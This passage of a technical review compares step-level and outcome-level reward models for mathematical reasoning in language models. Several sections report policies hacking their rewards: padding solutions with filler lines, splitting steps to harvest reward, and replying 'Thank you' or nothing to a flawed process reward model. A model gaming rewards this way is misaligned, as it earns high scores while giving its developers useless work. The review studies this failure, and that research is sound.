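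The team also varied how much of the data was labeled with the location of the first error, while every solution kept its right-or-wrong verdict. This bears on Lightman and colleagues' explanation for the PRM's advantage, which they had not tested separately. With no locations, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.0% at N = 8 to 38.2% at N = 128, well below majority voting. With locations for a tenth of the data, it fell from 52.4% to 47.6%, and with all locations it rose from 53.0% to 56.6%. The locations mattered most at large N, where the formula for V_N puts the most weight on the highest-scored solutions. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. An ordinary ORM trained on the same data reached 49.2% at N = 128, so the conditional design seems to work especially badly without locations.

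When scores are comparable across problems, the number of samples can also vary by problem. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) does this by converting a PRM's scores into predicted probabilities of success and picking candidates whose probability exceeds a threshold. On MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, accuracy rose steadily with the average number of samples for nearly every pairing of six policies and three PRMs.

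Selection can also happen while a solution is still being written. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps, a scorer keeps the most promising partial solutions, and the policy continues from those. With a total of 100 samples on MATH500, Zhang and colleagues found little difference between the ordinary PRM and the ORM, although step scorers should have their biggest advantage in beam search because an ORM learns to judge finished solutions. Both scored about 58% with a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, and they were within a point of each other at 7 billion. Only the conditional model was clearly ahead, at 63% with the smaller scorer and 64% with the larger one.

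*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a scorer trained only on final results picked correct answers more often than a PRM trained only on human step labels. The paper tested scorers on MATH500 with solutions from six policies and averaged the accuracy over N from 8 to 128 samples. One random attempt was correct 64.4% of the time. The PRM raised this to 69.1%, and the outcome scorer raised it to 73.9%. The outcome scorer was ahead for all six policies.

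This does not cleanly reverse the 2023 result. The PRM learned from a random fifth of PRM800K, while the outcome labels came from a different and larger set, in which a language model had filtered out many cases where the answer and the reasoning disagreed. That filtering removes some of the false positives that weaken an ORM. The team also scored each solution by the PRM's probability for the last step rather than the product over all steps. PRM800K has no labels for the lines after a first mistake, so this PRM should be least reliable on the last step of a wrong solution. The team did not compare either method with a majority vote. Still, developers today face a similar choice between a modest set of expensive step labels and a larger set of cheap outcome labels, and the outcome labels gave better results in this test.

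One of the six policies, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, accounts for much of the gap. On its solutions the PRM reached 46.0%, below the 51.6% from picking one at random. Without that policy, the outcome scorer's average lead shrinks from 4.8 points to about 2.5. Gan and colleagues suggest that the PRM struggles because reasoning models often notice and correct a mistake partway through, while the rule behind PRM800K disregards everything after the first error.

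Their own scorer tracks the probability p that the reasoning so far contains no unresolved error. Each new line has a "break" probability α of spoiling a sound argument and a "repair" probability β of fixing a broken one, so that

p_new = p × (1 − α) + (1 − p) × β.

Suppose p is 0.95 and the next line contains a slip, with α = 0.8 and β = 0, so p drops to 0.19. If the following line catches the slip, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.9, p recovers to 0.92. A product of step probabilities would stay at about 0.19, since it can never rise. However, modeling repair helped answer selection only slightly. Setting β, the repair probability, to zero lowered average accuracy from 74.4% to 73.6%.

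The same design allows a comparison of labels with the scorer held constant. In choosing among finished answers, the scorer reached 72.0% when trained on step labels alone, 74.2% on outcome labels alone and 74.4% on both, so adding step labels to outcome labels made almost no difference. On *PROCESSBENCH*, where the task is to find the first error, it scored 58.3 with step labels alone, 56.2 with outcome labels alone and 65.8 with both.

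## Training a model on step rewards

OpenAI's experiment did not settle whether a policy trained on step rewards solves more problems in a single attempt than an otherwise identical policy trained on outcome rewards. DeepMind had run such a comparison the year before OpenAI's announcement.

### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K by expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes many solutions to each training problem, a filter keeps the good ones, and the researchers fine-tune the model on those. They ran five rounds and kept the model with the lowest error on the test problems, which makes every method look slightly better than it is.

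The methods differed in the filter:

- Answer training took 96 solutions per problem and kept those with the correct final answer.
- ORM training took 96 solutions and kept the one with the highest ORM score.
- PRM training built a solution line by line. The policy proposed 96 versions of the next line, the filter kept the one with the highest PRM score, and the policy continued from there for at most 15 lines.

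The answer filter accepts the £84 solution that added trips to crates, so the policy trains on it. An ORM or PRM may reject that solution.

Some policies started as the raw model with five worked examples in the prompt, and others as a version fine-tuned to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions. The researchers counted this fine-tuning as process supervision because it shows the model every step. The table gives final-answer error as a percentage for one greedy attempt, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, and for two ways of using 96 attempts. Trace error is for the solutions the reward model chose.

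| Start | Further training | One greedy attempt | Majority vote | Reward model chooses | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | None | 54.3 | 41.4 | 27.8 | |
| Prompted | Answers | 36.4 | 23.8 | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Prompted | ORM | 31.5 | 18.8 | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation | None | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.8 (ORM), 14.1 (PRM) | 4.4 (ORM), 3.5 (PRM) |
| Imitation | Answers | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
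| Imitation | ORM | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation | PRM | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 | 3.8 |

When a reward model chose among the attempts, the policies trained on the ORM and the PRM scored 0.2 points apart, a difference of about three of the 1,319 test problems. The ORM-trained policy beat reranking alone by 2.1 points, and the PRM-trained policy beat it by 1.2.

The greedy column measures the policy itself. Training on the PRM cut the error there from 41.1% to 34.4%, hardly better than the 35.0% from training on answers. Training on the ORM cut it to 31.2%, with 42 fewer wrong answers than the PRM. The line-by-line search may partly explain this gap, because the PRM policy learned from lines chosen separately. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues had found that choosing lines this way at test time raised final-answer error by one or two points compared with choosing among whole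 solutions.

The trace errors seem to favour step feedback more clearly, but much of the difference comes from selection. Uesato and colleagues write that every model trained directly on answers had a high trace error, 12.4% at best, but their own results include an exception. The policy that started from imitation and then trained on answers had a trace error of 12.1% when a majority vote picked its solutions and 3.7% when an ORM did. The policy was the same in both cases, so the ORM must have filtered out flawed solutions after the policy generated them. Training on the PRM gave 3.8%, no better than the 3.5% from PRM reranking without reinforcement learning.

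These rates are also rough. Annotators checked 200 problems per model, and the 12.4% figure averages over a range from 2.1%, if two raters had to agree on a mistake, to 22.8%, if one was enough. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, every model got 60–70% of the answers wrong, with no visible difference between types of supervision.

The researchers trained the ORM on 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, or roughly 680,000 solutions. To make the PRM, they copied the ORM's weights and trained them a little further on 1,560 solutions with human step labels. The experiment therefore compares the ORM with a slightly modified version of itself.

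This fits Lightman and colleagues' explanation for their different result, that process supervision works better than outcome supervision when there are enough labels. They had 800,000 step labels, about 80 times DeepMind's 9,856. More labels can explain why their scorer was better at choosing solutions, but it is a guess that a policy trained on that scorer would have improved as much.

### Why a scorer that ranks well can train badly

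Reinforcement learning traditionally credits an action with the sum of all the rewards that follow it. If a PRM scores every line between 0 and 1, a longer solution therefore gets more reward. The table uses the courier problem and the invented PRM scores from earlier, which were 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 for a sound solution, and 0.98, 0.97, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60 for the £88 solution, which has a subtraction error. In the third row, the policy adds ten copies of the line "each crate holds 12 bottles", which is true and scores 0.97 every time.

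| Solution | Lines | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5 | 4.83 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| £88, wrong | 5 | 3.25 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| £88, wrong, padded | 15 | 12.95 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

All three rules rank the first two solutions correctly, so testing the scorer on ordinary solutions would not reveal the problem with the sum. The problem appears when the policy can change how it writes. Under the sum, a wrong answer with ten empty lines added scores far higher than a correct one, so the policy can raise its reward without learning any arithmetic.

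If bad lines score below zero, the policy can also keep its total score higher by stopping before the hard part of a problem, where it is likely to lose points.

A PRM also becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because it was trained on solutions from an earlier policy. In best-of-N selection the policy is fixed, so it rarely writes anything unlike that training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including kinds of text that were never labelled. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on accuracy in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. At intervals during training, they paired correct and incorrect solutions from the current policy and checked how often a reward model could tell them apart. A frozen reward model started with high accuracy and gradually lost it, while one that they kept updating on the policy's new solutions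 improved.

Rare flaws in the PRM also matter more in training than in best-of-N selection. Suppose one solution in 100,000 contains a meaningless phrase that the PRM scores very highly. With best-of-1,860 selection, the phrase would appear on fewer than 2% of problems. In a training run that samples 512 solutions per step, it would first appear only about once in 195 steps, but rewarding it makes the policy more likely to write it again. If each update doubled the odds, 17 updates would take the phrase from one solution in 100,000 to more than half of all solutions.

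### Crediting a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the sum for most of the trouble and replaced it. People who use PRMs for selection often score a solution by its worst step, so Cheng and colleagues trained the policy towards the same quantity. Their method, called PURE, credits every step up to the worst one with the worst step's score, and gives later steps nothing. In practice they use a smooth version that needs only a change to the rewards. If r(i) is the PRM's score for step i, the new reward is

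r*(i) = r(i) × exp(−r(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(−r(j)/T),

and the algorithm then sums these new rewards as usual. The fraction gives low-scoring steps a large weight. As the temperature T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score and all the others drop to zero, so extra lines add nothing.

One of their training examples asks for the result of rotating a complex number about a point. The policy wrote three planning steps and six solution steps, and made its first mistake at step 5. The last column applies the formula at T = 0.1, the setting used in the main experiments. The credits are shown before the algorithm subtracts the group average.

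| Step | PRM score | Summed credit | PURE credit, T = 1 | PURE credit, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 (first mistake) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
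| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the sum, this update makes the planning steps more likely and every solution step less likely. Repeated over many problems, it teaches the policy to write a plan and never carry it out, which Cheng and colleagues observed in training. PURE discourages the whole solution, as a check on the final answer would. At T = 1 it discourages the first mistake most. At T = 0.1 it discourages the four sound steps before the mistake as much as the mistake, so this setting loses much of the precision that step feedback should provide.

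The PRM in these experiments learned from PRM800K, OpenAI's human step labels, so PURE is the closest of the recent methods to what OpenAI proposed. Cheng and colleagues trained policies on about 8,000 MATH questions, one with the PRM alone, one with checked answers alone, and one with both. When they used both, only a tenth of the problems had answers.

With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy averaged around 30% over five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With PURE, training on the PRM alone roughly matched training on answers. For the policy built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, Cheng and colleagues report averages of 49.3% for the PRM and 48.3% for answers, but their five benchmark scores for the PRM policy average 48.3%, so the two methods tied.

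The mixed run reached 53.3%, but 4.5 points of its 5-point lead over answer training come from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% (33 of 40 questions) and answer training scored 60.0% (24 of 40). The lead was more evenly spread for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, where the mixed run gained 4 to 5 points on four of the five benchmarks. The same five scores are reported for that model's PRM-only policy and, in a test of different temperatures, for a mixed run of 230 steps, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

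PURE delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In the run trained on the PRM alone, the PRM's reward rose sharply at step 270 while the number of correct answers fell. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. A PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can give a high score to a polite opening that contains no error, even if no solution follows. All the PRM-only runs eventually ended this way. Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so their results don't show the later collapse. Someone training on the PRM alone would need an answer key to know when to stop.

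Two other failures came from implementation details. One way of subtracting the group average penalised solutions with more steps, so the policy learned to write each solution as one very long step, which left the PRM no separate steps to check. Another run included answer checks but doubled the process rewards, and the policy began producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The checker rewarded them, and training collapsed within five updates. Answer checks therefore prevented the empty replies but not all hacking.

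### Step rewards without step labels

Cui and colleagues avoided both step labels and a frozen scorer. In their method, PRIME, the reward model is a copy of the policy that keeps learning during training. Its only labels say whether each solution's final answer was right. Its reward for a token y(t) is

r(t) = β × log( p(t) / q(t) ),

where p(t) is the probability the reward model gives the token, q(t) is the probability a fixed reference model gives it, and β is 0.05. The researchers train the reward model so that the total over a solution predicts whether the answer is correct, and they use the individual terms as rewards for each token. A token with a probability of 0.6 under the reward model and 0.3 under the reference earns about 0.035. One with 0.05 and 0.20 loses about 0.069. A padding line that both models find equally likely earns nothing.

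PRIME trains the policy on step rewards together with the ordinary reward for a correct answer. Like a gain from Math-Shepherd's automatic labels, a gain from PRIME is little evidence that human supervision of steps improves capability.

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 worked solutions, then trained it on mathematics and programming problems using PRIME, their step-reward method. They tested it on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks. Their main result is a score of 43.9% after 592 training steps, up from 28.8% before reinforcement learning. The answer-only run stopped at 240 steps, so the fair comparison is with PRIME's score at that point, 41.0%.

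"Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards" reports 36.9% for the answer-only run, but that run's seven scores average 38.1%, which reduces PRIME's lead from 4.1 points to 2.9. Both runs used an algorithm that compares each solution with the average of the others for the same problem. With three other reinforcement-learning algorithms, adding PRIME raised the average by 1.7, 1.8 and 3.6 points at the same 240 steps. The gain therefore varied by algorithm but was positive for all four.

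PRIME also reached the final rewards of answer training in 40% of the training steps. A reward model that Cui and colleagues first trained on 500,000 extra solutions did worse than one that started as a copy of the policy. They suspect that the extra solutions, which other models wrote, were too different from the policy's own.

### Rewarding only the lines before the mistake

Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), a 2026 method from Liu and colleagues, uses a PRM more narrowly, only to find the first wrong step in a solution whose final answer is wrong. They chose this use because benchmarks test PRMs on it, and because the first mistake has a definite position, whereas a step's score has no obvious correct value.

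Under VPPO, a correct solution earns 1 as usual, and a wrong one earns a smaller reward, 0.5 in the experiments, on each token before its first mistake. For example, a group of four solutions to the courier problem might contain one correct solution and three wrong ones, each sound for the first 40% of its tokens. If the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and does no further scaling, the average under answer training is 0.25, so every token in the correct solution gets +0.75 and every token in the wrong ones gets −0.25. Under VPPO, each wrong solution averages 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the group average is 0.4. Tokens in the correct solution then get +0.6, tokens before a mistake get +0.1, and tokens from the mistake onwards get −0.4.

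The sound lines can still get a negative value in an easier group. If two of the four solutions were correct, the average would be 0.6 and the sound lines would get −0.1. For a model already tuned to follow instructions, Liu and colleagues raised such negative values to zero.

They give two observations in support of protecting these openings. Of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. They also took 30 questions from the 2025 AIME and found eight that the model had failed on all 32 attempts but could solve when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. The second observation is weaker than it looks because the model had up to 1,024 more attempts per question, 32 from each of up to 32 openings. With 1,024 attempts from scratch, it would probably also solve some questions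 that it failed in 32.

Liu and colleagues also analyse an idealised tree of reasoning steps in which few paths lead to the right answer. They prove that the number of samples needed for H steps grows roughly as 2^H / H with answer rewards, but roughly as H with their scheme. For 20 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this means about 52,000 samples against 20. The advantage is far smaller in practice because real solutions have many correct paths and real PRMs make errors in locating mistakes.

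The first version of VPPO was easy to exploit. The prompt told the policy to number its steps, and the program treated each "Step" marker as the start of a new one. If a long step contained a mistake near its end, the policy could split it into many short steps and collect reward for all of them except the last. The average number of steps grew quickly during training. Liu and colleagues countered this by withholding reward from the last part of the correct text before the first mistake, a part as long as the question. On a problem as short as the courier's, none of that text would be rewarded, so the method suits longer solutions.

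The gains over answer training were between 1.4 and 1.9 points, averaged over eight benchmarks and 16 attempts per question. For the 8-billion-parameter model, one benchmark, the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, accounted for about 0.9 of the 1.4 points. On two other benchmarks, that model did slightly worse than the answer-trained version.

In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues also tested the more obvious approach of averaging the PRM's step scores, mixing the average with the answer reward, and giving the result to the whole solution. This did worse than answer rewards alone for all three models, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. Another method, which used the fraction of correct steps as the reward for a wrong solution, did worse than answer rewards alone for two models and 0.2 points better for the third. Adding step information to the reward therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy,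 even with a PRM that finds first mistakes well.

### Step rewards only when every attempt fails

A model learns nothing from comparing solutions within a group when all of them are wrong. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G of its attempts fail is (1 − p)^G. For 16 attempts, this is 44% when p is 5% and 85% when p is 1%. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that 45.6% of groups from a 1.5-billion-parameter model had no correct solution on MATH training problems, and one pass of answer training lowered this only to 39.9%. On a harder set of problems, the figure stayed near 80%.

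VeriGate uses a PRM only for groups in which every answer is wrong. Each token's reward is then the sum of the PRM's scores from that token's step to the end, normalized by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate trains on answers alone, so an error in the PRM can never overrule the answer check. Agrawal and colleagues have good reason to restrict the PRM, because they found that its scores separated right from wrong solutions fairly well on MATH, but that many correct solutions to harder problems scored low.

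Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to all these sums, or multiplying them by the same positive number, leaves the update unchanged, so a policy gains nothing from a stylistic trick that raises every score in the group equally. The proof does not cover padding, which lengthens one solution relative to the others. Suppose two wrong solutions have 5 and 10 lines and the PRM gives every line 0.9. The first line's sum is 4.5 in the short solution and 9.0 in the long one. The group average is 4.2, so the update favours the longer solution. The gate limits this problem, but on MATH the update would still depend on the PRM's scores in around two-fifths of the groups.

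Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by about 20% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 12% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It is unclear from their abstract whether these are percentage points or relative increases. On a baseline of 40%, a relative gain of 20% would be 8 points. They also report less reward hacking than in runs that trained directly on combined PRM scores.

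### The gains, and the compute behind them

The table shows the single-attempt results. The mix of benchmarks differs by method, so only figures in the same row are comparable. VPPO's answer-only baseline is GRPO, the group-comparison algorithm that DeepSeek used.

| Method | Starting model | Answer rewards only | Step rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
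| PURE | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| PURE | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| PRIME | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned | 38.1% | | 41.0% |
| VPPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | | 35.4% |
| VPPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | | 38.0% |
| VPPO | Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 42.9% | | 44.8% |

Only PURE tested step rewards on their own, and its policies did about as well as those trained on answers until they began to hack the PRM. OpenAI presented process supervision as an alternative to outcome supervision, but in these results it at best matched outcome supervision for training a policy. The evidence is better for using step rewards alongside answer checks, where all seven comparisons show gains of between 1.4 and 5 points. These gains are smaller and less certain than the PRM's lead in OpenAI's selection test. Combining the two also requires problems with checkable answers,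 and DeepSeek-AI trained on that kind of problem without learned reward models.

None of the comparisons matched compute. PURE and PRIME compared runs by number of training steps, but each of their steps takes more compute because a second model has to score the solutions. PURE's scorer has about 7 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the 1.5-billion-parameter policy it helped train. PRIME runs and trains a second model the size of the policy, and also runs a reference model.

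Faster learning could still make up for the extra compute per training step. PURE's runs with a PRM reached a given accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% of the training steps that answer training took, so they would save compute if each step used less than 3.3 times as much. PRIME took 40% of the steps, so its limit is 2.5 times. But neither paper's main comparison shows what final score answer training would reach with the extra compute, for example with more attempts per problem or a longer run.

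VPPO comes closest to a matched test. Liu and colleagues report that each training step takes about 1.1 times as long as with GRPO, so an answer-only run with 10% more steps would show whether step rewards help those three models at equal runtime. That figure excludes the work of building the PRM, which another team had already trained.

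## Reasoning models trained on answers alone

The policies in those matched tests had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and step rewards added at most 5 points to what answer checks achieved. DeepSeek-AI trained a far larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without step rewards, and its score on a competition exam rose by 62 points. That run is the strongest published evidence that a capable reasoning model doesn't need process supervision.

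### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe

DeepSeek-AI started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to continue text. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on example answers before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI skipped that stage because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

A short template instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Mathematical answers also had to be in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could check them. The format reward had the same weight as the reward for a correct answer, and neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained.

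Each training step used 32 questions with 16 solutions to each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million solutions. DeepSeek-AI counts the run as 1.6 passes through the training questions, which implies roughly 208,000 distinct questions. It capped solutions at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 tokens after that. Accuracy and solution length both jumped when the cap went up.

DeepSeek-AI gives the cost of the run in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of its paper. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it cost $202,000, or about four cents per solution. This excludes the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base and the earlier experiments on smaller models.

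As training went on, the solutions grew longer and the model began to check its own work. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. No rule rewarded these words. They presumably spread because solutions that included a check reached the right answer more often, although longer solutions would contain more of them anyway.

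### How much of the gain came from the answer rewards

On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, single-sample accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This exaggerates the gain, because the starting model had not yet been trained to answer questions. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek-AI made from the same base model by ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 39.2%. Compared with that score, answer rewards raised accuracy by about 39 points.

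In this run, accuracy improved most on the hardest problems, where Lightman and colleagues had argued that judging only the final answer is most limiting. On MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% at level 5, the hardest level, and from about 78% to 95% at level 4. Accuracy at levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. Rewarding only the final answer clearly didn't stop the model from learning on hard problems. The results don't show that answer rewards work better on hard problems than on easy ones, because the easy ones had little room to improve.

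The gains depended on the base model. DeepSeek-AI first tried this kind of training on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME problems. As their solutions got longer, the models started to repeat themselves. Only models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. One likely reason is that answer rewards provide no training signal when all 16 attempts at a problem fail, which Agrawal and colleagues found happens often with a small model. A strong base model already solves some hard problems, and training can build on those successes.

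Drawing more samples from a model without this training raised its score far less. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME problems in one attempt and 13.4% by majority vote over 64 attempts, roughly one extra problem out of 30. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek-AI released after further training stages, scored 79.8% in one attempt. On a wider set of 2024 contest problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o attempts used more tokens than one R1 solution and barely raised GPT-4o's score. DeepSeek-AI attributes this to the samples in a vote being independent, so that none can correct a mistake in another.

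However, GPT-4o is not the model R1 was trained from, so the gap reflects every difference in how the two companies built their models. Majority voting is also a poor way to use 64 attempts at hard problems, as the AMC questions in OpenAI's 2023 test showed. The 13.4% is therefore weak evidence of how many correct answers a good scorer could have picked from the same attempts.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

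DeepSeek-AI used no learned reward model, neither an ORM nor a PRM, for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* gives hacking at scale and the burden of retraining as reasons, and these apply to both kinds of model. The *Nature* supplement adds that DeepSeek-AI had tried a PRM early in the project, and it lists three problems.

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. The courier problem has one calculation per line, but a long solution may start on one method, make an estimate, drop the method and come back to it later.
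- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale. Cui and colleagues point out that a wrong step can even help, by ruling out a branch of the search.
- The policy learns to exploit the PRM, which DeepSeek-AI calls inevitable.

In its account, DeepSeek-AI gives no scores and doesn't say how large the PRM was, where its labels came from or how it converted step scores into rewards. The conversion method could have decided the result, as it did for Cheng and colleagues when they stopped summing step scores.

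DeepSeek-AI also warns that its failures with PRMs do not imply that they can't produce effective reasoning models. It says that PRMs are good at reranking solutions and guiding search, which agrees with what OpenAI measured in 2023. For reinforcement learning, it judged the benefit of PRMs to be limited compared with the extra compute, which does not mean that step rewards made the policy worse.

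The supplement does include a graph of reward hacking, but for a different kind of reward model, which scored how helpful a response was. Over some 700 training steps, the reward rose while performance on CodeForces programming problems fell. DeepSeek-AI used that kind of model in training R1, along with a safety reward model and a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. To limit the damage, it used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage. The correctness reward for mathematics, code and logic still came from rules. The graph is good evidence that policies hack learned reward models, but weaker evidence about process reward models in particular.

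Comparing two training algorithms, GRPO and PPO, bears more directly on giving credit partway through a solution. GRPO, which DeepSeek-AI used, compares the final rewards of a group of solutions. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a value model to predict the final reward from a partial solution. A setting called λ controls how much each token's credit depends on these predictions rather than the actual result. At λ = 1, the result counts in full for every token. At λ = 0.95, a common default, the result's direct weight for a token written 100 tokens before the end is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the value model's predictions determine nearly all of that token's credit.

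DeepSeek-AI compared PPO and GRPO on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1, where training relies less on the value model's predictions. DeepSeek-AI thinks these predictions are especially difficult in long reasoning, because the reasoning model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. The value model learns from final results, so a PRM trained on good step labels might still work. But a PRM also has to judge unfinished reasoning, and Gan and colleagues (2026), studying solutions that repair their own mistakes, found the same weakness in a PRM trained on human labels.

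DeepSeek-AI also abandoned Monte Carlo tree search, in which a value model guides the policy through many possible next steps. The method had worked for the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek-AI could not train a value model precise enough for repeated rounds of search to keep improving the policy.

### What other developers have disclosed

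Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, made a similar choice at about the same time, training its model Kimi k1.5 by reinforcement learning without PRMs, value functions or tree search. It credited its results to longer contexts and better policy optimisation. Two developers thus reached competitive results without step rewards, though Moonshot's success doesn't show what a PRM would have added.

Alibaba's Qwen team kept learned reward models but applied them to finished responses. The general reinforcement learning stage for Qwen3 covered more than 20 tasks and used three sources of reward: rules, a language model that graded responses against a reference answer, and, for tasks with no reference, a reward model trained on human preferences. According to Cui and colleagues, Alibaba had used a learned reward model with 72 billion parameters to train an earlier mathematics model with 7 billion.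 Learned rewards evidently don't ruin every training run, even in mathematics. DeepSeek-AI itself later trained a model to verify proofs.

Cui and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading models relied mainly on verifiable outcome rewards and had shown no meaningful progress with denser rewards. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits program-checked answers with driving the recent progress of reasoning models. Both statements can only describe what developers have published.

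OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained o1 and o3, its first reasoning models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that OpenAI is believed to have combined PRMs with outcome rewards, but this is an inference from the 2023 research and a general description of reinforcement learning in o1's safety documentation. The Interconnects article *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* speculates that OpenAI used outcome rewards plus extensive feedback from language models on intermediate reasoning. In that account, a model finds where a chain of reasoning went wrong and writes a correct next step, and the policy continues from there. This would be close to process supervision but would not use a PRM.

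If either guess is right, OpenAI, which published the case for process supervision, kept using some form of it. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 79.2% by OpenAI's own figures and R1 scored 79.8%. These scores don't show whether step feedback helps or hurts capability, because the two models also differ in pretraining, data and compute, and those differences could hide a large effect in either direction.

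### Enough is not the same as best

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score is a lower bound on O(B), the capability of the best outcome-supervised system, given a very strong base model and 101,000 GPU-hours. There is still no comparable figure for P(B), the capability of the best process-supervised system, because no developer has published two runs at this scale that differ only in the reward.

"Answers alone" also describes only the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Uesato and colleagues counted imitation of worked solutions as process supervision, and by that standard R1-Zero had received plenty of it before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek-AI similarly says that pretraining let the model write plausible candidate solutions and reinforcement learning identified the good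 ones.

Qwen2-Math-7B was released before o1, and so before long reasoning traces from such models were in circulation. After about 10,000 updates on answer rewards, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Answer training could therefore work without traces from an earlier reasoning model to copy, though Qwen2-Math had surely been trained on ordinary worked solutions. The result also weakens the earlier finding that small models don't benefit from it, at least for one already specialised in mathematics.

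Another DeepSeek-AI experiment shows that training on answer rewards can leave much of a model's potential unused. The team trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on answer rewards for more than 10,000 steps and fine-tuned another to imitate 800,000 examples generated with R1.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
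| Answer rewards | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Imitating R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Imitating R1 beat training with answer rewards on every benchmark, by 25.6 points on the AIME. Nobody judged the steps, so this isn't process supervision as OpenAI meant it, and R1 itself owed much of its skill to answer rewards on a larger model. But the 32-billion-parameter model was capable of far more than it had achieved with answer rewards. Answer rewards may also leave some gap at another scale, and step rewards might close part of it.

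Small controlled experiments on tasks with exact step checks give some support to this idea. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the share of the reward that depended on matching a known chain of reasoning in logic problems, with the rest depending on the answer. With answer rewards alone, performance on abductive problems, which require explaining a set of observations, fell below that of the pretrained model. Giving the reasoning a weight of 0.2 reversed the loss. The paper's main comparisons count an answer only if the reasoning also passes the check. If this comparison used the same rule, it favoured models trained on the reasoning.

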